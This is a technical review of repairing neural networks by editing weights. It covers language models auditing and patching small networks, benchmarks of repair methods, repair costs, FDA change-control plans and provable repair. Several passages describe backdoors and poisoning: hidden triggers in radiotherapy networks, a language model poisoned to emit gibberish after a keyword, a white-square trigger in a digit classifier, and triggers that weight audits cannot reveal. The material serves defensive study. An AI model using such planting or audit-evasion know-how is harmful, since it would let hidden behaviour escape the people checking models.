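In one pilot network, two first-layer units were almost never active and one second-layer unit never fired. Claude rebuilt the missing rule in these three units. One first-layer unit now depends only on the coverage goal and the jawbone limit, and the other only on the jawbone volume and the target volume. The second-layer unit combines their outputs and fires only when both conditions of the rule hold, which pushes the score above zero.

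Claude changed 22 parameters across three units. Each of the two first-layer units had eight input weights, and Claude set six of them to zero and rewrote the other two, which makes 16 changes. The remaining changed parameters are the two weights from these units to the second-layer unit, the weight from that unit to the score, and the three units' biases.

Requiring two conditions at once takes some ingenuity, because a ReLU unit only adds up its inputs. One solution is to let one unit veto the other:

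u = max(forced volume − 0.1, 0)

v = max(jawbone limit − coverage goal, 0)

g = max(u − 80v, 0)

If the coverage goal exceeds the jawbone limit, v is 0 and g equals u. If the limit is higher by at least 0.3 Gy, 80v is at least 24. The forced volume cannot exceed 28 − 0.05 × 80 = 24 cc, so u is always less than 24 and g is 0. For the impossible request above, u is 7.7 and v is 0, so g is 7.7 and the unit fires. If the jawbone limit were 70 Gy, v would be 3.5 and 80v would be 280, so the unit would not fire. Claude's three units have the same effect.

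This edit is interpretable in all four senses. It consists of 22 numbers, few enough for a person to read, in units that had done almost nothing before. Together, the numbers encode one sentence of the protocol. The effects are predictable because the rest of the network works as before, so nearly all changes must come from the new detector. The tests described earlier support this, since they showed almost no regressions.

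Gradient training did not find this kind of edit. If a unit outputs zero for an input, it still outputs zero after a tiny change to its weights, so the gradient for that input is zero and can't guide training. When Nusrat and Nusrat let training change only the units that Claude had edited, it made no progress from the nearly inactive ones. Starting from active units, the best run caught 78 per cent of the jawbone cases but also changed many other decisions.

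The cord repairs were simpler still. Claude repaired all three networks that had the outdated cord rule by changing the biases of one to three first-layer units. Each of these units gives the cord floor a weight w and the cord limit a weight of about −w, and the network divides doses by 10 before using them. If d is the floor minus the limit and b is the unit's bias, the unit switches on when w × d/10 + b > 0, or d > −10b/w. With w = 1 and b = −0.26, it stays off for every shortfall below 2.6 Gy. Setting b to 0 makes it switch on whenever the floor exceeds the limit.

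### Comparing the repairs

Nusrat and Nusrat compared Claude's edits with two fine-tuning methods and a script. The script was given the rule that was broken and wrote an exact detector for it into the least active units, but did not check which decisions this broke.

| Repair | Networks repaired | Parameters changed | Right decisions broken, of about 420,000 | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
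| Claude's edits | 16 of 18 | Median 3, at most 53 | None in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others | Protocol and weights; minutes to tens of minutes |
| Fine-tuning, original schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | Median 3, at most 114 | 200,000 labelled requests; about 3 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, constant step size | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | Median 32, at most 2,538 | 200,000 labelled requests; 0.6 seconds |
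| Script | 18 of 18 | Those of a few units | None in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the other 6 | Name of the broken rule |

The row for Claude overstates its success, because it counts only successful repairs. Claude also edited a seventeenth network, which had a hidden trigger. It wrongly blamed the jawbone rule and changed one parameter. The edit left the trigger in place and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, all on requests that should have gone to a physicist. Fine-tuning on the original schedule never did that much damage.

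Fine-tuning also had an advantage, because its 200,000 examples included the cases that the fault affected. Here, a few lines of code can label the examples by applying the protocol, but an owner who can write that code has little need for the network. In most applications, people would have to know which kind of examples to collect and then label them by hand.

The script shows why an exact description of a repair isn't enough. It edited only a few units, and a person could state precisely what each detector did. The edits still caused thousands of regressions in some networks, presumably because those networks had been using the units it overwrote. Claude's advantage over the script must therefore come partly from choosing which units to overwrite and what numbers to put there. The same number of changes, of the same sizes but in random places, did worse, leaving an average error of 51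 per cent on the faulty requests and damaging the rest of the network.

### Where the edits failed

A description of a network can be true on paper but false when a computer runs the network. To build new detectors, Claude wrote weights of up to 20 million. Many systems run networks in 16-bit arithmetic to save time, and the usual 16-bit format cannot hold a number above 65,504. Every edit with a weight of 100,000 or more failed in that format, including two of the four pilot repairs and two of the three jawbone repairs in the main experiment. In these networks the score overflowed and became undefined. An undefined score does not count as above zero, so every request went to automated planning, even those that needed a physicist, and accuracy fell to 24.8 per cent.

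The veto described earlier needs a factor of only 80, so an exact rule probably does not require such large numbers. An owner could limit their size but should still test a repair in the arithmetic that the model will use.

Other networks written by language models are fragile in similar ways. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, had language models write networks that play unpublished games. Switching to a less precise number format changed the decisions of 11 of 60 networks. Random noise as large as the first step of ordinary further training removed most of their success. If the same holds for repairs, an owner who keeps training a repaired model may lose the repair.

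Claude found the hidden trigger in only one of three networks and declared another free of faults. Nusrat and Nusrat add that an attacker can build triggers that no efficient inspection of the weights reveals, so a clean audit cannot prove that a network has no triggers.

Claude also had trouble confirming that healthy networks had no faults. It audited five and cleared two without prompting. It cleared a third only when told to answer at once, and called that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Some of this was because a safety filter interrupted many of these audits. But confirming that nothing is wrong also requires checking the whole network, whereas examining a single unit can be enough to find a fault.

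The faults that Claude found were all visible in single units. A rule that made no difference during training leaves weak weights on its inputs. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the average size of the first-layer weights on each rule's inputs and picked the rule with the smallest average. This identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one, including the pilots and four larger networks. A second statistic, the switching point −10b/w, identified all three outdated cord rules.

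They knew what to look for when they chose both statistics, whereas Claude did not, and a statistic is not itself a repair. Claude also did more than guess from the protocol. Without the weights, it named the jawbone rule as the most likely fault in all three attempts and predicted the opposite error. With the weights, it named the right rule in all nine networks where one of the other three rules was hidden.

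Testing was still the better way to find faults. Running all 21 networks against the coded protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty network from every healthy one. Reading the weights added a repair and a written account of how the network worked. However, nobody judged those accounts. Nusrat and Nusrat did not switch off the units Claude named to check whether those units did what it claimed. The study therefore tested the repairs much more thoroughly than the explanations.

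### The evidence a repair relies on

An editor may also find the right weights to change for reasons unrelated to what those weights do. Aluguvelly damaged two models that answer questions about images by rescaling rows of the projector, adding noise elsewhere and reversing some signs. GPT-6 Astra then tried to repair them using code and a few accuracy scores, but without the original weights. On SmolVLM it raised accuracy from 38.5 to 83.9 per cent, slightly above the undamaged model's 83.3. The repair was large, changing 1.79 million weights, but its location is known and most of it can be stated in one sentence: each damaged row was divided by the factor that had scaled it.

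The repair depended on an unintended side effect of the experiment. Both models store their weights in 16 bits, but Aluguvelly computed most of the damage in 32-bit arithmetic, which left extra digits only on the damaged weights. Astra used these digits to locate the damage and work out the scaling factors. When Aluguvelly rounded the digits away, the damaged models gave the same answer to every test question as before, but five of six sessions on SmolVLM returned no edit. On the second model, LFM2-VL-450M, the average gain fell from 17.1 points to 3.6.

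A real fault may not leave such digits. The problem doesn't arise in the radiotherapy study, because its faults came from training data, and Nusrat and Nusrat rounded every weight to four decimal places. The weak weights on a hidden rule's inputs are a different kind of clue, because they are part of how the fault works.

An edit can be completely understood without being the right one. In one session, Astra worked on a damaged, rounded copy of LFM2-VL that answered "no" to 94 of 96 yes-or-no questions. Astra multiplied the numbers that represent the word "yes" by 1.15. The model then answered "yes" 62 times, and its accuracy rose by 8.3 points. The edit was easy to locate and describe, and its effect was easy to predict, but it left the underlying damage in place.

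### Correct diagnosis without repair

Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, tested whether an editor who has found a fault can correct it, using networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated game. In each round, the network receives the opponent's last move and chooses between two actions. The opponent is one of several types with known probabilities, so Crayton could compute the best possible policy exactly.

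Crayton changed the action that each of six networks chose in one state by altering two entries in its output weights. A mid-size open language model from DeepSeek received the weights and a description of the opponents. It had to return a patch and name the shortest sequence of opponent moves after which the network chose the wrong action. It made three attempts at each network.

It diagnosed the fault correctly in 5 of 18 replies and repaired the network in 4, but did both in only 2, so half of the repairs came without a correct diagnosis. The median patch changed one entry, but fixing the planted fault required changing two.

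The task's wording partly explains why the patches were so small. The prompt mentioned a change "in one output", and when Crayton rephrased it, the median patch grew to two entries. But the number of successful repairs, 2 of 18, did not rise. Choosing the right values was harder than knowing how many to change. All four original repairs changed a single entry and met the standard by reaching a different policy that scored as well as the intended one.

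In 62 of 66 replies, the same language model recovered the complete set of rules that a network followed. The contrast with Claude's 16 repairs may come from differences between the language models, but the tasks also differed. The radiotherapy protocol states its thresholds, so an editor that knows which rule is missing also knows most of the numbers. The game gave no information about how large the two new weights should be. With 18 replies from one model, the true repair rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 45 per cent.

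### How much the language models read

In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could tell from raw weights which game a small network had learned to play, repair a failing network and write new ones from scratch. They called this *weight-space programming*. The studies described here are recent preprints whose main results concern small networks. Several raise doubts about how much a model understands when it reads weights.

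*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) reports a three-day study at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude each named the right game in all 12 attempts, and their accuracy fell to chance when the weights were shuffled, so they were using the weights. But a person can do much the same. Each input of these networks stands for one kind of object in one cell of a 10 × 10 grid, so colouring the grid by the size of the first-layer weights shows where each kind of object appeared during training, such as the paddle along the bottom row in Breakout.

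Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games they chose themselves, to go beyond familiar ones. Astra recovered the layouts but mostly missed how the games worked. In Whac-A-Mole, for example, it found the nine holes and named the game, but described the agent as collecting moles by stepping on them. The agent actually hits a mole by choosing the action that normally does nothing. This is the more serious kind of mistake for repair, because an editor who misunderstands an action may change the wrong weights.

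Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, is more sceptical. Ahmed gave Claude the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Claude correctly found that the outputs of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, fell into two groups, vehicles and animals. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude still found the groups in their new positions but named the classes in the usual order, and it was wrong about all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted. In a network trained on satellite images, it took the output for trees to mean "frog".

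Ahmed concludes that Claude did accurate arithmetic on the first and last layers and filled in the meaning from memory. This conclusion rests mostly on single runs without tools, and Ahmed did not test editing. The criticism is also weaker for the radiotherapy networks, where the instructions named every input and there was no famous dataset to remember.

Researchers have since added controls to distinguish reading the weights from guessing. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) lists several, including shuffled units, flipped signs and Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison with the weights withheld. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), a replication with Claude, adds ten untrained networks, in which a reader should find nothing to report.

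Reading a network works best when a language model has written it. Goworek and colleagues gave Astra's Breakout network to Claude and to Astra in separate sessions and asked each for an equivalent Python program. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Both also showed that the network predicts where the ball will land and ignores the bricks. An edit written by a language model may therefore be easier to understand than the trained network around it. A person could then explain the repair without knowing what else in the model depends on the same units.

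Language models are harder to read than any of these networks. Goworek and colleagues trained a small one on text poisoned to make it produce gibberish after a keyword. Given the weights of this model and a clean one as plain text, Astra identified the poisoned model in all 10 runs, but it never found the keyword or described its effect. Repairing such models is harder still. Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) report in *WeightBench* that the best language models cannot yet do it reliably from the weights.

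## What a repair costs

The three seconds that fine-tuning took on a radiotherapy network cover only the change itself. They leave out the 200,000 labelled requests that the training used and the commissioning that a hospital would have to repeat. To compare repairs fairly, an owner has to count six kinds of cost:

- Finding the cause: working out which data, layers or weights produce the fault.
- Preparatory computation: whatever a method needs before it can start, such as extra models trained on parts of the data.
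- Making the change: training, searching or solving for new weights, including the attempts that fail.
- Checking: testing both the fault and the behaviour that should stay the same.
- Renewed approval: getting permission to use the changed model, where a regulator or customer requires it.
- Running cost: whatever the repair adds to each later use of the model.

Some repairs depend on preparation done before anyone knows of a fault. NeuRecover, a repair method from Fujitsu, compares the model's current weights with those from a point in training when the model correctly handled an input it now gets wrong. It therefore needs copies of the model saved during training. According to *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Fujitsu's engineers had no such copies of the model they wanted to repair, so they had to use a simplified version of the method.

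Checking becomes slow when people have to judge the answers. Finding no regressions in 10,000 tests puts an upper limit of about 3 in 10,000 on the regression rate, but an expert who needs a minute per case would spend 167 hours on them. For a classifier, the owner can avoid most of this work because every regression changes the model's answer. If the repaired model agrees with the original on 9,900 of the inputs, the expert has to judge only the other 100, which takes less than two hours.

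### When an edit pays for itself

The owner pays the running cost at every use and all the other costs once per repair, so

total cost = one-off cost + uses × running cost

Suppose a shop's chatbot keeps quoting an outdated returns policy. An edit to its weights would cost $6,000 to find, make and check, and would add nothing to later use. A patch would cost $500 to write and check, but it would add 200 tokens of instructions to every request. If processing a million tokens costs $1, the patch adds $0.0002 per request. The two repairs cost the same when

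6,000 = 500 + uses × 0.0002

which gives 27.5 million requests. In general,

break-even uses = (one-off cost of edit − one-off cost of patch) / running cost of patch

A service that handles a million requests a day reaches the break-even point in four weeks, and from then on the edit uses less total compute. A service with 10,000 requests a day would take seven and a half years, and its owner will probably have replaced the model by then.

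Failed edits raise the break-even point. If only one edit in four works, and the attempts are independent, the owner should expect to pay for four. The repair then costs $24,000, and the break-even point rises to 117.5 million requests. Further faults lower it, because the running costs of patches accumulate. With ten such patches in place, every request carries 2,000 extra tokens.

### Sixteen methods on five datasets

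In a comparison presented in 2026 at ICSE, a software engineering conference, You and colleagues measured the one-off computing time of many repair methods and the damage they did. They started from 36 published methods and dropped one because it was too old and 19 more because they could not reproduce or adapt them. Of the remaining 16, six work on the whole model, usually by retraining or fine-tuning it on extra or reselected data. Two work on chosen layers and look for small changes that correct the failing inputs. The other eight look for the neurons or weights most responsible for the errors and adjust only those.

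Every method was tested on the same five image classifiers. The smallest was LeNet5, an 8-layer network that recognises handwritten digits (MNIST) with 97.9 per cent accuracy. The largest was DenseNet121, with 249 layers and 71.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The other three classified faces (UTKFace), small photographs (CIFAR10), and the same photographs with some in greyscale (CIFAR10S).

You et al. wanted to prevent the test data leaks that practitioners had complained about. They took any extra examples a method needed from a separate repair set, used a validation set to choose which repaired model to keep, and used the test set only for the final measurement. They ran each method three times on each dataset.

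| Kind of method | Number of methods | Usable results | Mean repair rate | Mean negative flip rate | Mean relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-model | 6 | 25 of 30 | 14.82% | 1.94% | +0.17% |
| Neuron-level | 8 | 32 of 40 | 7.32% | 1.72% | −1.01% |
| Layer-level | 2 | 6 of 10 | 5.99% | 0.94% | −0.50% |

The study's printed formula for the repair rate needs correcting. It divides the number of corrected inputs by the total number of tests, but the reported values make sense only as shares of the original model's errors. LeNet5 got only 2.1 per cent of the MNIST tests wrong, so by the printed formula no repair of it could score above 2.1 per cent. Yet the study gives a repair rate of over 70 per cent for one method, Apricot.

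The mean repair rate of 14.82 per cent is a smaller gain than it seems beside the negative flip rate of 1.94 per cent, because it is a share of only the tests the original model got wrong, while the negative flip rate is a share of all tests. With these averages, a whole-model method would improve accuracy only if the original model got more than about 13 per cent of its tests wrong (1.94/14.82 ≈ 0.13). For neuron-level methods the threshold is about 23 per cent. These figures are rough because the averages combine five very different datasets and leave out the cases in which a method failed.

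Of the 63 usable results, only 11 corrected more than 5 per cent of the errors without lowering accuracy. Whole-model methods produced ten of these, and layer-level and neuron-level methods produced the other one, out of 38 results.

The methods that changed more of the model generally corrected more errors but also made more right answers wrong. Editable Training, which trains a network so that later corrections disturb it less, corrected 36.5 per cent of the errors on CIFAR10S but turned about 12.4 per cent of all test answers from right to wrong. GenMuNN, which makes small random changes to suspicious weights and keeps the ones that help, corrected no errors and broke no right answers on four of the datasets, including CIFAR10S, where it took 52 hours.

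### Time and model size

The runs took between 13 seconds and 323 hours on a machine with two graphics processors. A selection shows how the times varied:

| Method | Kind | MNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | Whole-model | 13 h 46 min | 227 h 7 min | Accuracy fell by over 10% |
| HUDD | Whole-model | 1 min 5 s | 6 h 46 min | 12 h 6 min |
| FSGMix | Whole-model | 9 min 5 s | 13 min 7 s | 25 h 32 min |
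| 3M-DNN | Layer-level | 17 s | 49 s | Ran out of memory |
| REASSURE | Layer-level | 13 s | 4 min 15 s | Unsuited to the network |
| Arachne | Neuron-level | 1 min 12 s | 18 min 51 s | 7 h 41 min |
| GenMuNN | Neuron-level | 4 h 26 min | 38 h 50 min | 2 h 25 min |
| INNER | Neuron-level | 35 s | 12 min 55 s | 2 h 9 min |

Apricot is slow because it first trains 20 further models on different parts of the training data. It then moves each weight towards the models that classify an input correctly and away from those that do not. On CIFAR10 this took about 17,000 times as long as 3M-DNN, which took 49 seconds. But 3M-DNN left the accuracy on CIFAR10 unchanged and made no correct answers wrong, so it can't have corrected any of the test errors.

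HUDD and FSGMix achieve more for the computation they use. HUDD groups the failing images by what happens inside the network and retrains on images similar to typical members of each group. On CIFAR10S it raised accuracy by 5 per cent in about three hours, but it also turned 6.6 per cent of all answers from right to wrong. FSGMix uses a few failures to create altered training images that resemble them. It raised accuracy slightly on all five datasets and caused few regressions on all but ImageNet, where its negative flip rate was 3.5 per cent.

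For models of this size, computing time matters more as a delay than as an expense. If a two-processor machine rents for $1 an hour, the longest run costs $323 but takes more than 13 days.

On the ImageNet network, the largest, 7 of the 16 methods produced no usable repair. Apricot, Editable Training and a third whole-model method each cut accuracy by more than 10 per cent, and 3M-DNN ran out of memory. The other three either did not fit the network's structure or needed earlier versions of it, which were not available. Fu and Li's REASSURE, for example, requires at least three fully connected layers in a row.

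Even methods that ran on larger models often performed worse on them than on small ones. Apricot corrected over 70 per cent of the errors on MNIST, but only 2.6 per cent on CIFAR10S. You and colleagues conclude that current methods suit small models better. The evidence only partly supports this, because each network was paired with a different dataset, and classifying CIFAR10S images is harder than reading digits. The study also included no language models.

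### Interpretability as a guide to the fault

*Interpretability Based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes INNER, the method in this comparison most directly based on interpretability. INNER uses a model probe, a technique for studying what a network's internal activations represent, to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. It then adjusts the neurons that contribute most. Its training objective brings the internal features of failing inputs closer to those of normal inputs.

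On ImageNet, the method was the fastest of the nine that worked, and on MNIST only the two layer-level methods were faster. You et al. attribute its speed to training the chosen neurons, whereas many other neuron-level methods search for new weights by trial and error.

However, INNER was among the worst methods for regressions. Its negative flip rate was between 1.4 and 1.8 per cent on the three easier datasets, 5.3 per cent on ImageNet and 9.6 per cent on CIFAR10S. On MNIST, the original network got 105 of the 5,000 test images wrong. INNER corrected 23 of these errors but introduced about 88 new ones, nearly four for every correction. The net loss of about 65 correct answers matches the fall in accuracy that You and colleagues report, which also supports reading the repair rate as a share of errors.

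Chen and colleagues claim that INNER repairs networks while ensuring accuracy, fairness and robustness. The later comparison supports the fairness claim. INNER reduced the difference in treatment between groups by 34 per cent on UTKFace and 8 per cent on CIFAR10S, the best results of any method. Robustness improved on CIFAR10 and ImageNet but worsened on MNIST, where slightly altered images fooled the repaired network 99.7 per cent of the time.

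Like the script in the radiotherapy study, INNER may have changed neurons that the network also used for correct answers. Chen and colleagues also report that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons INNER had found, so INNER may be better at finding the neurons to change than at changing them. Neither study tested whether a person could understand the finished repair, so INNER's results are little evidence of what an interpretable repair would cost.

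### Running more than one model

An owner can reduce regressions by keeping the original model in service alongside the repaired one. You et al. tried several ways of combining the two. Soft voting averages the probabilities from both models. Hard voting picks the label with the most votes, but with only two models every disagreement is a tie, which goes to the more confident model. Three other methods first estimate how much each model's confidence can be trusted.

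They applied these methods to five repairs and published detailed results for one, Apricot on UTKFace. In that repair, combining the models reduced regressions, unfairness and vulnerability to altered images, while accuracy stayed relatively high. They reported similar trends for the other four.

Averaging the original and repaired models' probabilities can preserve a right answer that the repair would have lost. If the original gives the right one of two labels a probability of 0.9 and the repaired model gives it 0.4, the average is 0.65 and the right answer wins. But averaging can also undo a correction. If those same probabilities are for the wrong label, the wrong answer wins by the same margin. Voting works best when the original is less sure of its wrong answers than of its right ones, as Dutta and colleagues found for compressed language models. You and colleagues add that voting treats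 the symptoms of a bad repair without fixing their causes.

They did not measure how much computation voting takes. The original and repaired networks are usually the same size, so running both roughly doubles the computation for each use, whereas the edit alone adds none.

*NNrepair*, a method from 2021, shows that the same set of corrections can be applied with or without adding computation each time the network runs. It scores each connection in a chosen layer by the average strength of its signal on failing inputs minus the average on passing inputs. It then uses a constraint solver to find small changes to the highest-scoring weights. Solving for all the classes at once would be too hard, so NNrepair builds a separate *expert* for each class. An expert is a copy of the network with a few changed weights, which should recognise its own class better than the original does.

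To classify an image of a digit, the system computes the layers before the repaired one once. It then computes the remaining layers separately for each of the ten experts and combines their answers. The developers timed this on 10,000 images with a small MNIST network:

| Repair | Time per image compared with the original |
|---|---|
| Last layer, ten experts | 1.04 times |
| Intermediate layer, ten experts | 7.76 times |
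| Intermediate layer, three best experts | 3.07 times |
| Experts merged into one network | No measurable difference |

A repair to the last layer adds little computation because the ten experts share almost all of the processing. A repair to an earlier layer requires the system to repeat more layers. Combining the answers takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond.

The original network classified 96.34 per cent of the test images correctly. The slowest arrangement, ten intermediate-layer experts combined by voting, had the same accuracy but required nearly eight times the computation. The three best experts reached 96.54 per cent. Merging those three into one network removed the extra computation but lowered accuracy to 96.38 per cent, losing most of an already small gain.

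Merging worked much better on a network with a planted backdoor, which had learned to classify any image with a white square in one corner as a 7. Last-layer repair raised accuracy on such images from 10.4 to 55.9 per cent, whether the experts ran separately or were merged. Both versions lost about three percentage points on ordinary images. An owner should therefore test a merged version before using the extra computation to run the experts separately.

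The repair required a moderate amount of one-off computation. Generating the constraints took 15 to 60 minutes per expert on an ordinary computer, and solving them took less than a minute. Ten experts would therefore take two and a half to ten hours, or less if several run at once.

### The search for a repair without regressions

The time for one run of a method can understate the total time the change takes, because the owner may need many runs to find acceptable settings. Fujitsu's engineers ran into this problem with a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes for security uses. They had 10,186 images. Their customers, many of whom are not computing experts, may expect an update not to break anything that worked before, as with ordinary software.

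The engineers tried three repairs. One was for partly hidden cars and another for cars seen from the front or back. The third was also for front and back views, but they made these rare in the training data and common later, to imitate a change in the images the system receives. They adjusted the settings by hand, trying 66 combinations in all, and ran each one ten times.

These 660 runs produced repairs without regressions for both sets of front and back views, but not for partly hidden cars. The engineers define a repair without regressions as one that keeps every right answer within the group under repair. They suspect that partly hidden cars were harder because objects can cover a car in so many ways. The successful repairs corrected the fewest images where the mix of images had changed.

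The method, NeuRecoverLite, first selects weights that affect failing images but not passing ones, then searches for better values. It scores each candidate by adding the share of faulty images corrected, a constant α times the share of right answers kept in a sample, and terms for the network's remaining error. Raising α from 4 to 6 reduced both regressions and corrections. The engineers could also set the score to zero for any candidate with even one regression. Some settings left the weights almost unchanged.

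A larger sample of right answers made the results worse. With α = 6 and a sample of 500, each broken answer lowers the score by 6/500, or 0.012. With a sample of 1,000, it lowers the score by only 0.006, while each correction raises the score as much as before. The search therefore accepted more broken answers, although the owner had put more resources into preventing them. An owner who enlarges the sample should raise α in proportion.

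Fujitsu's engineers do not say how long their runs took. In the comparison by You and colleagues, the full NeuRecover took 35 minutes on MNIST. At that rate, 660 runs would take 16 days on one machine. The search also favours easy corrections, because every corrected image adds the same amount to the score. An owner could run the search hundreds of times and still not correct the rare case that prompted the repair.

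### Renewed approval

In regulated fields, a repair that takes seconds may still require a new application to the regulator. In the United States, medical device makers can avoid some of these applications with a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes changes in advance. Congress created the mechanism, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its current guidance on such plans for AI devices in August 2025, replacing the December 2024 version.

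FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to market the device. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can carry out the modifications it describes without a new application for each one. The guidance covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to an existing one, De Novo for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest devices.

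A modification in the plan must generally keep the device's intended use and the conditions for which doctors may use it, according to Mondaq's *Small Change*, which summarises the December 2024 edition. Changes to a device's inputs or to the equipment it works with may qualify. The FDA decides case by case and may accept a modification for one device but refuse it for another. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that guidance of this kind is not legally binding.

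These plans suit repairs that a maker can foresee. The maker of a scan-reading program might expect hospitals to buy new scanners, and could specify in advance how it will fine-tune the program on images from them and what tests the result must pass. An unforeseen repair is harder to cover, and before the audit nobody could have described the detector that Claude built for the missing jawbone rule. A plan might have allowed for corrections to any rule in the protocol, but only if the FDA had accepted such a broad description.

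With a plan, the maker bears the cost of approval up front. If preparing the plan costs P, and each new application it avoids would have cost S, the plan lowers the total cost of approval once the maker has carried out more than P/S covered repairs. The maker still has to run the promised tests for each repair, so the plan does not reduce the cost of checking.

The rules for generative AI are less settled. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, with comments open until 19 October. The paper sets no current requirements, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But the FDA recognises in it that changes to a device's prompts, retrieval methods and guardrails can alter its behaviour, as can changes to the model itself, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input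 For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). If the FDA came to require the same evidence for all these changes, a patch would be no easier to get approved than an edit. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, which would turn part of the one-off cost of checking into a running cost.

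## Repairs that come with a proof

Testing can put an upper limit on the rate of regressions, but it cannot show that there are none. For some networks an owner can go further and prove something about the repaired model f′. There are two separate guarantees to look for:

- *Meeting a specification*: for every input x in a stated set, f′(x) lies within stated limits.
- *Preserving the original*: for every input x in another stated set, f′(x) = f(x).

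A method can prove that a repair meets its specification, that it preserves the model's other behaviour, or both. Most methods prove the first and try to limit damage elsewhere by keeping the change to the weights small. Some also prove that no smaller change would meet the specification, but this does not prove that other behaviour is preserved.

The stated set can be a finite list of inputs or a region containing infinitely many inputs. A rule such as "never turn towards an intruder within this distance" covers a region, so no list of tests can prove that a model follows it.

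### Separating the switches from the values

An obvious approach is to treat the weights as unknowns and solve for them. This is hard because changing a weight in a ReLU network can affect both how steeply a unit's output rises and where the unit switches on. For example, a unit that computes max(x − 1, 0) switches on when x exceeds 1. Raising its weight from 1 to 2 gives max(2x − 1, 0), which rises twice as steeply and switches on earlier, at x = 0.5. Because units switch on and off as the weights vary, the network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

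*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) splits the work between two copies of the network. The *activation channel* keeps the original weights and determines which units are on for each input. The *value channel* computes the output, using the on/off pattern from the activation channel. The copies start out identical, so together they initially behave exactly like the original network.

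The repair then changes one layer of the value channel. This cannot switch any unit on or off, so the output is exactly linear in the change. Let Δ be the list of changes to that layer's weights, and let Jₓ hold the amount by which each output rises per unit of change in each weight. Then

f′(x) = f(x) + JₓΔ

and the repair is the solution to

minimise ‖Δ‖ subject to Aₓ(f(x) + JₓΔ) ≤ bₓ for every listed x

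Here Aₓ and bₓ express the limits on the output as linear inequalities. For a classifier, they require the right label to score at least as high as every other. The size ‖Δ‖ is either the sum of the absolute changes or the largest absolute change. This is a *linear program*, which standard software can solve in polynomial time. If there is no solution, the software proves that no change to this layer of the value channel can meet the specification.

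The guarantee covers only the inputs in the specification, so even the smallest weight change that meets it can change other outputs by more than the correction itself. For example, a single ReLU unit with weight 1 outputs 2 at x = 2, where the specification requires at least 3. Changing the weight by Δ gives 2 + 2Δ, so the smallest sufficient change is 0.5. This also raises the output at x = 10 from 10 to 15, five times the correction at x = 2.

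The owner can protect chosen inputs by adding the constraint JₓΔ = 0 for each one. Null-space edits to language models also use this condition. Here, protecting x = 10 would require 10Δ = 0, which forces Δ to be zero and rules out any repair. A layer with many weights offers more ways to satisfy both the repair and protection constraints, but the proof of preservation still covers only the protected inputs.

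### From points to regions

The inputs that switch on the same units form a *linear region*, on which the network's output is linear. If a linear function satisfies linear constraints at every corner of a region, it satisfies them throughout the region. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore divide the specified region along the boundaries between linear regions and apply the linear program to the corners of the resulting pieces. The repair does not move these boundaries because they depend only on the activation channel.

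Suppose the specification covers x from 0.5 to 1.5 and a unit switches on at 1. The corners are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the program checks x = 1 twice, once for each side. After the repair, the two sides can give different outputs. For example, if the unit's value weight rises to 2 but its switching point stays at 1, it outputs 0 just below x = 1 and about 1 just above it. Fu and Li criticise the method for producing such jumps, which would be a serious defect in a robot's controller.

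The number of linear regions limits this approach. A network with m units typically has on the order of mⁿ regions within an n-dimensional set of inputs. A network with 300 units would have roughly 300 regions along a line, 90,000 on a plane and 2.4 trillion in five dimensions. Sotoudeh and Thakur considered only lines and planes.

They tested the method on three networks. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy lost on ordinary inputs outside the specification.

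| Network | Parameters | Specification | Time | Loss after provable repair | Loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, photographs | 727,626 | 752 photographs, most of them misclassified | 8 min 28 s | 5.3 points | 13.4 or 15.4 points |
| Digit classifier (MNIST) | 88,010 | 100 lines, each from a clear digit to a foggy copy | 10 min 56 s (second layer), 18 s (last layer) | 2.4 points (second layer), 5.9 points (last layer) | 3.2 or 31.4 points |
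| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,350 | A safety rule on 10 planes | 21 s | 0 of 5,466 inputs | 650 of 5,466 inputs |

The SqueezeNet result is the best from ten layers, chosen by the same accuracy loss that the table reports. Trying all ten one after another took over four hours. Two layers had no solution, and another timed out.

On the digits, fine-tuning's results varied widely with its settings. With good settings it lost only 3.2 points, took 1.6 seconds and raised accuracy on unseen foggy digits by 60 points, compared with 43 to 46 for the provable repairs. The linear program's advantages there were its guarantee for every degree of fog along the 100 lines and that it needed no search for good settings.

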